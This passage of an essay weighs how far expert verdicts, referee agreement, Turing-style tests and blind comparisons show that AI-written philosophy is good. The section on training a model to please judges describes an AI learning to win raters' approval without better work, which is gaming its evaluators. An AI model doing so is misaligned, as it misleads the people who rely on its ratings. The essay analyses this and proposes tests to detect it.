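| Pfau's encyclopedia test | AI, against ideas by human philosophers | Pfau picks the most promising AI ideas; judges read summaries | Partly: summaries meant to hide the source | How impressive each idea is | Not known |
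| Goldstein's article | Mostly Claude | Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some arguments and corrected some errors | Not for the editor | Whether to publish | Published; the journal later banned AI-authored content |
| AI Philosophy Competition | Mostly AI | Some guidance allowed; entrants choose up to three essays and report their methods | No, judges know that the essays are mostly AI-generated | Quality of essays | Due at the end of January 2027 |

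## How reliable expert judgement of philosophy is

Experts often disagree about the same human-written manuscript and miss many of its errors. Their verdicts on AI-written philosophy are unlikely to be more reliable. Most of the evidence on expert review comes from medicine, psychology and economics, because hardly anyone has measured how well philosophers judge each other's papers.

Judges' verdicts are a less reliable guide to a text's quality when the judges disagree about it (noise), when something other than quality, such as the author's name, pushes their verdicts in one direction (bias), or when they overlook errors (insensitivity). A journal can reduce noise by asking more referees, but this doesn't reduce a bias that all the referees share.

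### How often referees agree

Suppose two referees read the same 100 papers, and each recommends 40 of them for publication.

| | Second referee recommends | Second referee doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First referee recommends | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| First referee doesn't | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 60 papers. But if each had picked 40 papers at random, they would have agreed on about 52 anyway. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* gives the basic formula:

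$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of papers on which the referees agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. In the example, kappa is $(0.60 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52)$, or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

Real referees agree with each other about as much as these two do. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17.

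When referees give scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between manuscripts rather than between referees. Bornmann and colleagues put it at 0.34. If scores follow a bell curve, two referees who each compared the same two randomly chosen manuscripts would prefer the same one about 61 per cent of the time. They would agree more often if much of the disagreement in scores came from some referees being stricter than others, because strictness cancels out when one referee compares two manuscripts.

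Even 0.34 may be too high. Small studies reported more agreement than large ones, probably because journals publish small studies mainly when the results look good. When Bornmann and colleagues gave the large studies more weight, the figure fell to 0.23.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, argues that kappa understates how much referees agree when most verdicts are the same. If two referees each recommend 10 papers out of 100 and have three of these in common, they agree on 86 papers, but kappa is only 0.22. An alternative measure by the statistician Kilem Gwet, one of those the study favours, gives 0.83. However, 83 of those 86 papers are ones that both referees reject. If one referee recommends a paper, the chance that the other does too is only 30 per cent.

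Some disagreement between referees may be useful. Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat*, argues that critics have made too much of it. An editor may want one referee who knows the topic and another who can say whether anyone else will care, and these two will often disagree. This is a good defence of an editor who reads both reports and weighs their reasons, but it doesn't help much when we have only the verdict, such as a rating in a blind study or a journal's acceptance of a paper.

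### The scarcity of philosophy data

Bornmann and colleagues compared reviewer agreement in economics and law, the natural sciences, medicine and the social sciences and found no difference, but they had no category for the humanities. Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, say that research on peer review has "notably excluded" philosophy. Journals could supply the data, but very few philosophy journals keep refereeing statistics, according to Daily Nous' *A Little Rough Data About Journal Refereeing in Philosophy* (2022).

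The nearest figure for philosophy comes from reviews of research grants. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites a study that put the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 for the sciences. These figures give no sign that reviewers are much less reliable in the humanities, but philosophy may have been only a small part of the humanities and social sciences group.

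The reasons for disagreement are also unclear. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 grant reviews in Norway and found mostly small effects from factors such as the reviewers' experience and expertise and the area of research. Agreement may also depend on what referees are asked to judge. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at Elsevier journals, referees agreed about flow and structure for 72 per cent of manuscripts, but about whether the data supported the conclusions for only 53 per cent. These percentages aren't corrected for chance. If philosophers are similar, they will agree more often about whether an essay is well organised than about whether its premises support its conclusion.

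Lee and Schunn surveyed the editors of 25 general philosophy journals and received 17 replies. About 63 per cent of the editors sometimes decided on the basis of a single report. Some philosophy journals are also very selective. A commenter under Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) calculated that one journal had accepted 10 of the 510 papers submitted in 2022. With so few places and such inconsistent referees, it will have rejected many papers as good as those it accepted. Rejection by such a journal is therefore weak evidence that an AI-written paper is worse than published human work.

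A harsh report isn't much better evidence of a paper's quality. Lee and Schunn also had two people code 423 reviews of philosophy and psychology papers submitted to a cognitive science conference. Inflammatory comments appeared in 13 per cent of the philosophy reviews and 7 per cent of the psychology reviews, although the amounts of praise and criticism were otherwise similar. So a philosopher who calls an AI-written essay worthless may only be following the discipline's customs.

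### Famous names and unknown authors

In the best-known study of bias in refereeing, *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 published psychology articles by researchers at prestigious American departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that an article was a resubmission. Nine articles went through a full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

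Prejudice against unknown institutions could explain the rejections, but so could the journals' normal rejection rate of 80 per cent. If each of the nine articles had had an 80 per cent chance of rejection, the journals would have rejected at least eight of them about 44 per cent of the time. Peters and Ceci also didn't resubmit any articles under the original names, so we don't know whether those would have done better. The study is better evidence that peer review is inconsistent than that it is biased, because articles that had once passed review did no better than an average new submission.

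Other commentators doubted that prestige was the full explanation. Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, responded with a satirical "author's formula" for getting published, which was based on his review of research on journals and included avoiding important problems and not writing clearly. Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Bias in peer review*, later concluded that weaknesses in the research make it uncertain whether many supposed biases exist and how large they are.

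An experiment in economics had the control that Peters and Ceci lacked. According to *Pandora's Box*, a group from the University of Innsbruck invited about 3,300 researchers to review a paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his former student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42 citations on Google Scholar. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 65 per cent of those who saw only Inoua's and 48 per cent of those who saw no name. Everyone read the same paper, so the names must have caused the difference in rejection rates.

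*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found only weak signs of bias when 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rated abstracts with randomly varied countries and institutions. The effect may have been weaker here because an abstract gives a reviewer less room for doubt than a whole paper, or because a university's name carries less weight than a Nobel laureate's.

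The author's name may be good evidence for someone deciding what to read, as the argument on Daily Nous about human authorship suggests. But readers can already see the name on a published article, so a referee who bases the verdict on the name alone gives them no new information. Readers who trust both the author and the journal then count the same evidence twice.

In Lee and Schunn's survey, 90 per cent of philosophy journals hid authors' names from referees, but editors knew the names at about 81 per cent. Referees can also still see a paper's philosophical approach when its author is anonymous. Katzav and Vaesen's *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* (2017) argues, partly from the history of the journal *Mind*, that peer review has been, and still is, partisan about approaches to philosophy.

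### Errors that referees miss

Researchers can measure referees' insensitivity to errors by planting some in a manuscript and counting how many the referees report. The *British Medical Journal* did this with three papers on randomised trials. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, each paper contained nine major and five minor errors, and the 418 to 522 reviewers who assessed each one found an average of about 2.6 to 3 of the major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* also puts the average at about 2.6, and gives the total number of reviewers as 607.

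Reviewers reported an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, or about 29 per cent. If every reviewer had had a 29 per cent chance of reporting each error, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4. It was 1.9, so some reviewers were probably more careful or skilled than others. Some may have noticed more errors than they reported, since a referee who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other seven.

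*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an earlier medical study in which 68 per cent of reviewers did not notice that the results of a fictitious manuscript didn't support its conclusions. This error is closer to what a philosophy referee has to check for, because it lies in the step from evidence to conclusion.

There seems to be no published planted-error study in philosophy. Researchers could create one by taking a sound paper and, for example, changing the meaning of "free" between two premises or crediting an opponent with a view they never held. Philosophers might do better than the medical reviewers, because looking for bad arguments is a large part of their training. They might also report faults that aren't there. A commenter under Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023) suspects that referees who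 reject nearly everything see "obvious objections" that wouldn't look obvious to others. A good experiment would therefore include some papers without planted errors.

### Verdicts on text that readers think is AI-written

Readers' verdicts also depend on who they think wrote a text. In *A moral Turing test*, which has a co-author from Google DeepMind, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification. Some scenarios were everyday choices, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway vehicle from hitting five people.

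Another 230 people then read these answers one at a time. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, with a small bonus for every correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the decision and the justification. They identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time with the older model and 71 per cent with the newer one, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The newer model's answers were easier to spot, perhaps because they were more repetitive and pedantic.

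In the bridge dilemma and others like it, participants agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones. Yet overall, they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But participants judged for themselves which answers came from an AI, so they may have attributed answers to an AI because they disliked them. The word-level results are consistent with this: words such as "save" and "lives" were associated with disagreement, and participants also seemed to treat such cost-benefit language as a sign of AI. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to label the same answers "human" or "AI" at random.

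The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers to look more human, with simpler words and occasional spelling mistakes. Participants then found the AI answers harder to spot and no longer preferred them in the most emotional dilemmas. Fluent prose may have made the originals more persuasive, but the rewriting also cut each answer to a sentence or two, which may have removed some of its reasons.

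The participants came from Prolific, and 90 per cent lived in the UK and the rest in the US. The researchers tested them in early 2024 on models that were already old, so the results may not hold for current models. They may not hold for philosophers either, who are trained to assess an argument whether or not they like its conclusion. But many philosophers have strong opinions about AI, which could make a label matter more to them.

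A simple precaution is to ask for quality judgements before mentioning AI. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a representative sample of US adults first compared pairs of moral evaluations, assuming that people had written both, and later tried to identify which ones AI had written.

### The Sokal affair

In 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, that mixed deliberate nonsense about quantum gravity with fashionable theory. He then announced that it was a hoax.

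In a Daily Nous discussion of AI-written philosophy, one reader asked why publication in a prestigious journal wouldn't still be strong evidence that an AI-generated article is good. Another pointed to *Social Text*, which had published Alan Sokal's hoax article. A third replied that only the journal's editorial board had reviewed the article, and that its members weren't physicists.

The Sokal hoax showed that editors can publish nonsense about a subject they don't know. They may have trusted Sokal because he was a physicist, and so relied partly on his credentials when they should have asked a specialist to referee the article. Because no specialist reviewed it, we can learn little from the hoax about how well experts recognise nonsense. We also can't estimate from a single case how often such a hoax would succeed.

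A paper's acceptance is only as informative as the review that led to it. If an editor without training in logic accepts an AI-written paper on logic because it looks impressive, the paper hasn't passed an expert's judgement.

### Referee reports that AI may have written

Readers normally assume that a human reviewed a published article. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) describes a case that casts doubt on this. A PhD student in the US submitted a paper to a well-known philosophy journal and received two reports. The first was detailed and generally positive, and suggested substantial revisions. The second recommended rejection, and the journal rejected the paper. The student later showed the reports to someone who thought the positive one sounded like AI. A couple of detectors then labelled it entirely AI-generated.

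This is weak evidence about one report. The student hadn't noticed anything odd at first, and the referee may have read the paper closely and used a chatbot only to tidy up the notes. Daily Nous believed this was the first such complaint it had received about philosophy, but doubted it was the first case. It also cited a 2024 study that attributed 7 to 17 per cent of the sentences in reviews of computer science manuscripts to language models.

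If AI produced the verdict in one of a paper's two referee reports, only one expert has judged the paper. If the editor relied on that report alone, perhaps no expert has. Acceptance is then weaker evidence of quality, and readers can't tell which articles are affected because journals rarely publish referee reports.

AI referees are also biased. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had language models act as editors and reviewers for manuscripts from several sciences, with randomly assigned author identities. The models strongly and consistently favoured authors from prestigious institutions. Hiding the authors' identities should remove this bias, but probably not a preference for the kind of prose that language models write.

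Agreement between AI reports wouldn't be reassuring either. The Unjournal warns that human evaluators can give matching scores because they share prejudices or misread a paper in the same way. Two reports from the same language model could easily match for the same reasons, and kappa would count this agreement as reliability.

### More referees, more time and published objections

Experts may do much better together than a single referee does in one reading. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable the average of $k$ referees' scores is when a single referee has a reliability of $\rho$:

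$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The table applies it to the two estimates by Bornmann and colleagues. The last column shows how many of the major errors in the *British Medical Journal* study would be reported by at least one referee if each referee had an independent 29 per cent chance of reporting each error.

| Referees | Reliability, starting from 0.34 | Reliability, starting from 0.23 | Major errors reported |
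|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 64% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 93% |

The last column is optimistic, because several referees are likely to miss the same subtle error. The reliability figures only measure how well the average would match that of another group of similar referees. If all eight dislike a certain style of philosophy, their average will be very reliable but still unfair to work in that style.

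Choosing and organising reviewers differently may also help. Bornmann and colleagues describe a grant-reviewing trial in which a few paid experts read all the proposals in their subfield. With about four readers per proposal, reliability reached 0.88, but this was for ratings of the researchers, whose track records may be easier to agree on than the merits of a new idea. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which reviews 22 trials in biomedicine, found that training referees had little effect. Adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscripts, which suggests that philosophy editors might gain more from finding a logician for a formal paper than from training referees.

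Published objections also help by giving experts a narrower question to judge. The raters in the study by Cooper and colleagues agreed closely about each critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, probably because each contained a definite claim the raters could check. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Epistemologists reached similar agreement about these, and most came to accept that the view fails as it stands.

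But publication doesn't guarantee this kind of scrutiny. Sokal exposed his own hoax, so it isn't an example of critics catching an error over time. The articles that Peters and Ceci resubmitted had been in print for at least 18 months, and most of the editors and reviewers didn't recognise them. Even centuries of debate haven't settled the question of free will. Nobody seems to have run a direct test, which would have philosophers rate a set of papers after one reading, then again after discussing them and reading published replies. Some planted errors would show whether the second ratings were more accurate or only more alike.

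## What passing an expert's judgement shows about competence

A model isn't necessarily good at philosophy just because experts can't tell its text from good philosophy. The experts may have passed prose that is only fluent. Even if the text is good, it may have come from luck, copying or a person's choice among drafts.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues write that if being indistinguishable to experts is a measure of quality, the quality of DigiDan's answers was "often very high indeed". They also say that DigiDan has no philosophical opinions about consciousness, God or animal suffering, and they doubt that chess programs have beliefs about chess. These claims are compatible, because a chess program can beat grandmasters whether or not it believes anything, and a program could be a competent philosopher in the same sense if it reliably produced good philosophy.

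### How much a pass is worth

How much a pass shows about competence depends on what the judge would have rejected. Strasser notes that a language model's output can sound very convincing without being reliably true. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's texts are good philosophy and the rest are merely fluent. A lenient judge passes 90 per cent of the good texts and 60 per cent of the merely fluent ones, while a strict judge passes 60 per cent and 5 per cent. About 14 per cent of the texts the lenient judge passes are then good philosophy, compared with about 57 per cent of those the strict judge passes.

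The likelihood ratio of a pass is how much more probable a pass is if the text is good than if it is merely fluent. Multiplying the odds before the verdict by this ratio gives the odds after it:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{fluent})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{fluent})}$$

Before the judgement, the odds that a text is good are 1 to 9. The lenient judge's ratio is 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, so a pass raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14 per cent. The strict judge's ratio is 0.60/0.05, or 12, so a pass raises the odds to 12 to 9, a probability of about 57 per cent. The table applies both judges' pass rates to 1,000 texts.

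| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good texts passed, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Merely fluent texts passed, out of 900 | 540 | 45 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 12 |
| Share of passed texts that are good | 14% | 57% |

A pass from the strict judge is much stronger evidence that a text is good than a pass from the lenient judge, although the strict judge misses more good texts. A judge who passed everything would never miss a good text, but a pass from that judge would be no evidence of quality.

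The ordinary participants in the Dennett experiment rated how much each answer resembled something a real philosopher might say. On average, they gave Dennett's answers 3.11 out of 5 and DigiDan's 3.08. One of DigiDan's answers called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". The ordinary participants gave it 3.59, well above Dennett's average, while the Dennett experts gave it 1.20. The two scores measure different things, because the experts were rating resemblance to Dennett, and a vague remark can be typical of some philosopher but very unlike Dennett. Still, approval from readers who prefer that answer to most of Dennett's is weak evidence of quality.

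Much simpler programs have won people over. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

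Nobody seems to have measured how often expert philosophers pass merely fluent texts. Without that rate, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for any of the verdicts so far.

### Dennett on narrow tests

Dennett himself thought that passing a test could show that a machine thinks, provided the test was hard enough. *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004; first published in 1985) defends Turing's original game, in which the interrogator may ask about anything. Dennett argues that people underestimate how much a machine must be able to do to survive such questioning. He compares the game to quickly checking whether a city is great by asking if a visitor could, on a random day, hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain elaborate French dish. A city that offers all of these almost certainly offers much else, though these things don't make it great.

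The check is no longer good evidence of competence if the questions are restricted, because a program's builders can prepare for them. Dennett tried a program by Janet Kolodner that answered questions as Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. It answered many questions about Vance's meetings and travels well. But when Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it could answer neither yes nor no.

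The Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's game, had the same weakness. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held in Boston on 8 November 1991 under a committee that Dennett headed. Each program had to converse on only one topic. The winner's topic was whimsical conversation, so it never had to give a relevant answer, and five of the ten judges took it for a human. In his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), Dennett called the Loebner contests a "truncated, dumbed down version" of the Turing test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fairly unsubtle questions easily exposed all the programs entered over a decade.

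The experiment with Dennett's own answers was also a narrow test by his standard, since no judge could ask DigiDan a second question. A narrow test can still be good evidence of a narrow ability, such as writing a convincing paragraph on free will. But the result misleads people who take it as evidence that the model could write a whole article or defend the paragraph against objections.

### Block's machine and the echoing chess player

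Block argues that something with no intelligence could pass an unrestricted test. He imagines programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. When an interrogator types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the interrogator replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

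Block's machine would always respond sensibly, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He adds that someone with a photographic memory and no understanding could likewise hold a brilliant philosophical conversation if brilliant philosophers supplied the lines.

Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he wants to show that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Real language models are too small to work this way. If a questioner had ten plausible choices for each word, there would be ten billion possible ten-word questions and $10^{30}$ possible sequences of three such questions. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters can't store a reply to every sequence. If a program of that size handles arbitrary questions, it must be doing something more general than looking up replies,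 although this may still fall short of reasoning.

Another of Block's examples fits a fine-tuned model better. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but he is only copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Block concludes that a performance is misleading to the degree that it echoes someone else's intelligence. DigiDan didn't copy Dennett's sentences, but it may have echoed his arguments, in which case Dennett deserves some of the credit for its best answers. An echo may be enough for a reader who only wants a good argument, but it is a poor guide to how the model would handle a question that nobody has yet answered well.

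Block thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people designed it. So his argument doesn't settle whether a language model could be a competent philosopher.

### Sounding like Dennett and reasoning well

The Dennett experts had to say who wrote an answer, and some chose answers with obvious faults. Eight of them picked the answer that denies that a chess computer has better internal representations than people. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that few humans would think this needed denying. The experts may have recognised Dennett's topic and tone and overlooked the odd reasoning. They did reject other confused answers, giving 1.20 out of 5 to one on animal suffering that says you can't treat a dog badly and then immediately says you can treat him well or badly.

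A model can imitate an author without reasoning well, because it can repeat the author's conclusions without being able to derive them. This becomes harder as the task moves away from what the author wrote. A paragraph on free will, which Dennett wrote about often, demands much less than twenty pages on a puzzle he never considered. For the longer task, the model would have to work out which replies his principles allow, and that is a large part of reasoning well.

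In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt cite the DigiDan experiment as evidence that AI can already emulate analytic philosophers, and they expect language models to develop their own voices and make their own contributions in time. The experiment supports the claim about emulation but offers little support for the prediction, because DigiDan's task was to sound like a philosopher whose views were already in its training data.

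### One good text and a reliable ability

An excellent text may come from a process that would almost never produce another. Eva and colleagues imagine a man who tosses his laptop down the stairs and finds that it has generated an excellent philosophy paper. They think a journal should publish the paper, but its merit would be no reason to expect the laptop to produce a second one.

Language models do much better than that, but selection can hide how often they fail. In a comment on Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran recalls talking to someone who worked on AI proofs at OpenAI and had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but he thought only about ten papers were worth reading. The story is second-hand and concerns mathematics, but anyone who saw only those ten papers would greatly overestimate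 the rest.

Even without selection, a single pass is weak evidence of how often a model would pass. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it rules out only pass rates below 5 per cent, since a model that passes 5 per cent of the time has that same chance of passing on its first attempt. If 14 unselected texts all passed, we could rule out any pass rate below 80 per cent, because $0.8^{14}$ is about 0.044. But if the judge is lenient, even a perfect record wouldn't show that the texts were good.

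We don't always demand reliability from people. Gettier's reputation, for example, rests largely on one three-page article. If a model produced one article of that quality in every thousand attempts, it would be very valuable to philosophy, as long as someone could find that article. Mathematicians can discard many failures by checking proofs, but a philosopher would have to read most of the thousand attempts.

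### Training a model to please judges

A model can also learn what judges like, since developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. DigiDan had no such training because GPT-3, the model behind it, learned only to predict text. But anyone testing a current chatbot has to consider this effect.

Suppose this kind of training teaches a model to write in a way that appeals to the strict judge, who now passes 80 per cent of its good texts and 40 per cent of its merely fluent ones. If only 10 per cent of its texts are good, as before, the share that pass rises from 10.5 to 44 per cent, even though the work is no better. The share of passed texts that are good falls from 57 to 18 per cent, so a pass is weaker evidence that a text is good.

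A quick check works only as long as nobody prepares specially for it, and Dennett saw that his test for great cities had this weakness. He joked that Great Falls, Montana, could get on his list by hiring some musicians, basketball players and a cook and renting a cheap Rembrandt.

Training a model to please expert judges may teach it to argue well, if the judges are so hard to fool that good argument is the easiest way to please them. Graduate students spend years trying to please supervisors and referees, and most become better philosophers as a result. In philosophy, however, making a good impression may often be easier to learn than arguing well, because judges have no answer key and miss many errors. Researchers could test for this by using new judges whose tastes differ from those of the judges who rated the model's work during training. If only the original kind of judge rated its texts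 as improved, the training probably taught the model those judges' preferences.

### Why a failure shows little

A rejection is often weak evidence of poor quality. Suppose half of a model's texts are good. If the strict judge from the first example rejects a text, the probability that it is good falls from 50 to about 30 per cent. It doesn't fall further because this judge also rejects 40 per cent of good texts. If the lenient judge rejects the text, the probability falls to 20 per cent. A strict judge's pass and a lenient judge's rejection are therefore the more informative verdicts.

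If a judge treats a punctuation habit as a tell and rejects every text that has it, but the habit is equally common in good and bad texts, those rejections have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence about quality. Block made a similar point about the Turing test, in which a good judge might recognise a truly intelligent machine by its "machinish style". Asking judges whether the machine is intelligent, instead of whether it is a machine, wouldn't necessarily help, because they might be prejudiced against that style of thought.

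People can also fail a test of whether they are human because their answers are too good. Shieber reports that three judges at the 1991 Loebner contest mistook Cynthia Clay, a human participant who answered questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. One thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

Graham Harman observed on Daily Nous that some signs of AI writing are also faults that would get a human's paper rejected. A rejection based on those faults is evidence about the paper's quality. To find out whether a rejection rests on such a fault, an editor can ask the referee to identify the false premise or the step that doesn't follow. Another expert can then check that complaint without knowing who wrote the paper.

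### Human authorship as evidence

All these calculations start from the probability that a text is good before anyone has judged it, and information about the author can change that probability. Eric Schwitzgebel, a co-author of the Dennett experiment who thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions, argued on Daily Nous in 2026 that human authorship is evidence of quality. His argument can be read as a claim about this starting probability.

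Schwitzgebel's main premise is that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs". He believes an expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities even the expert may not be aware of. Someone who approves a model's draft doesn't supply the same evidence, because people reading a finished sentence easily accept a word that is only roughly right. He adds that he isn't asking philosophers to give up language models altogether.

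In the comments, Dale Miller agrees that authorship helps him decide whether to read an unpublished paper. But he thinks publication in a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence that it hardly matters whether a human wrote the article. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replies that articles vary greatly in quality even in some top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the referees.

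Which of them is right depends on how well the referees tell good papers from bad ones. Suppose 30 per cent of papers by human experts and 10 per cent of AI papers are good. The table shows how these percentages change among papers that pass.

| Likelihood ratio of a pass | Human paper is good | AI paper is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 39% | 14% |
| 12 | 84% | 57% |
| 100 | 98% | 92% |

If the ratio is 100, authorship hardly matters after publication, as Miller says, but it still matters a great deal if the ratio is 12. Referees agree so little and miss so many errors that the lower figures seem more realistic, which favours Grumpy Logician. Miller has a better point when he compares an AI paper with one by a human he knows nothing about, because Schwitzgebel's argument concerns experts and an unknown author may not be one.

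Another commenter, Matthew Braham, asks whether a convincing AI answer to the hard problem of consciousness (why physical processes come with experience at all) would not be worth reading. Kris Rhodes, with a similar question about the Riemann hypothesis in mind, replied that readers have to decide whether to read a computer-written text that is only *claimed* to be a solution. Rhodes is right that readers must choose before they know how good a text is. But the choice depends on how good models are at the time, so Schwitzgebel's advice could become outdated. One commenter already found that the better models were good at expressing what people had meant but failed to say.

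Distrust of AI texts can also go uncorrected, because a reader who gives up on every difficult AI passage will never discover which ones were worth the effort. A commenter called Meme used to assume that a human author's difficult passages would make sense with enough effort, but did not assume this of Claude's. Such distrust may still be a sensible way to save time.

Others care about authorship for reasons unrelated to evidence of quality. According to a 2026 post on Leiter Reports, philosophy is much more like literature than a hard science because it expresses a philosopher's history, outlook and voice, so where the ideas come from is crucial. If this is right, a blind test leaves out part of what makes philosophy valuable, even if it measures the quality of the arguments well.

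### The case for publishing AI papers

Eva and colleagues argue that if AI can write an excellent paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it. By "excellent" they mean original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful. They think AI could become especially good at noticing when authors are talking past one another, surveying literatures too large for one person, and finding proofs in formal areas.

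Eva and colleagues base their argument on the view that journals exist mainly to spread excellent philosophy. In one of their examples, Bob wakes up to find he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He submits it with a letter explaining what happened, and the editors accept it before they read the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most people to agree that the journal should still publish it. They think that if Bob's publications then mislead a hiring committee about his ability, that is the committee's problem. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* took the opposite view when it banned AI-authored content partly because journals certify talent.

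The example makes the editors' decision easier by telling us that Bob's paper is excellent. Real editors would know only that the referees liked it, so learning that the author was asleep would give them a good reason to check the paper again. Schwitzgebel grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, so his disagreement with Eva and colleagues is less about papers known to be excellent than about how journals should treat papers whose quality is still uncertain.

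Eva and colleagues propose a Sponsorship Model to reduce the risk. One or more philosophers would check an AI paper and its citations, vouch for it and submit it openly as AI work. Journals would also limit the number of sponsored papers, for example by allowing each philosopher to sponsor one a year, or by barring sponsors from submitting their own work to the same journal for a year. The second rule would give sponsors a strong reason to choose well, so more of the AI papers that reach referees should be good, as a share of the total. However, Schwitzgebel's worry about passive approval applies to sponsors too. They may catch an invented citation and still overlook a word that subtly changes the argument.

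The sponsor would also answer for the paper's mistakes. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, objects to naming language models as authors because they can't be held accountable. Eva and colleagues reply that the sponsor and the editors can be held accountable, and that journals already publish papers by authors who have died.

### Tests that would show more

Existing tests don't measure how often experts pass texts that don't deserve it, but researchers could measure this by planting errors. They could take 20 sound machine-written arguments, make a flawed copy of each in the same style, and show each judge one version of every pair. If the judges passed 60 per cent of the sound versions and 15 per cent of the flawed ones, the likelihood ratio would be 4. A pass would then raise a 10 per cent probability that a text is sound to about 31 per cent. Since both versions would have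 the same style, signs of machine authorship shouldn't favour either. But the result would hold only for errors about as hard to notice as the planted ones.

The Dennett experiment had no human imitators. Adding skilled parodists without philosophical training could show how often style alone can fool experts. If experts mistook the parodies for Dennett's work as often as they mistook DigiDan's answers, their mistakes about DigiDan would be little evidence that it reasoned well. The comparison would depend on the parodists' skill, and it wouldn't directly measure the quality of DigiDan's arguments.

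Researchers could measure quality more directly by having several judges rank human and machine papers on the same question, without telling them who wrote each paper or asking them to guess. Ranking would also remove the effect of some judges being stricter than others. To measure the model's usual ability, the researchers would need to use unselected machine papers. They still couldn't rule out that the rankings reflected a taste all the judges shared.

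Judges can test the model as well as the text by asking follow-up questions that request a new example, change a premise or raise an objection nobody has published. If each good answer were three times as likely to come from a competent model as from an incompetent one, and the answers were independent, three good answers would raise a 10 per cent probability of competence to 75 per cent. Answers from the same model aren't fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. Human philosophers should face the same questions, and the judges should rate the answers instead of guessing who gave them. Otherwise a recognisable style could decide the result, as it can in a Turing test.

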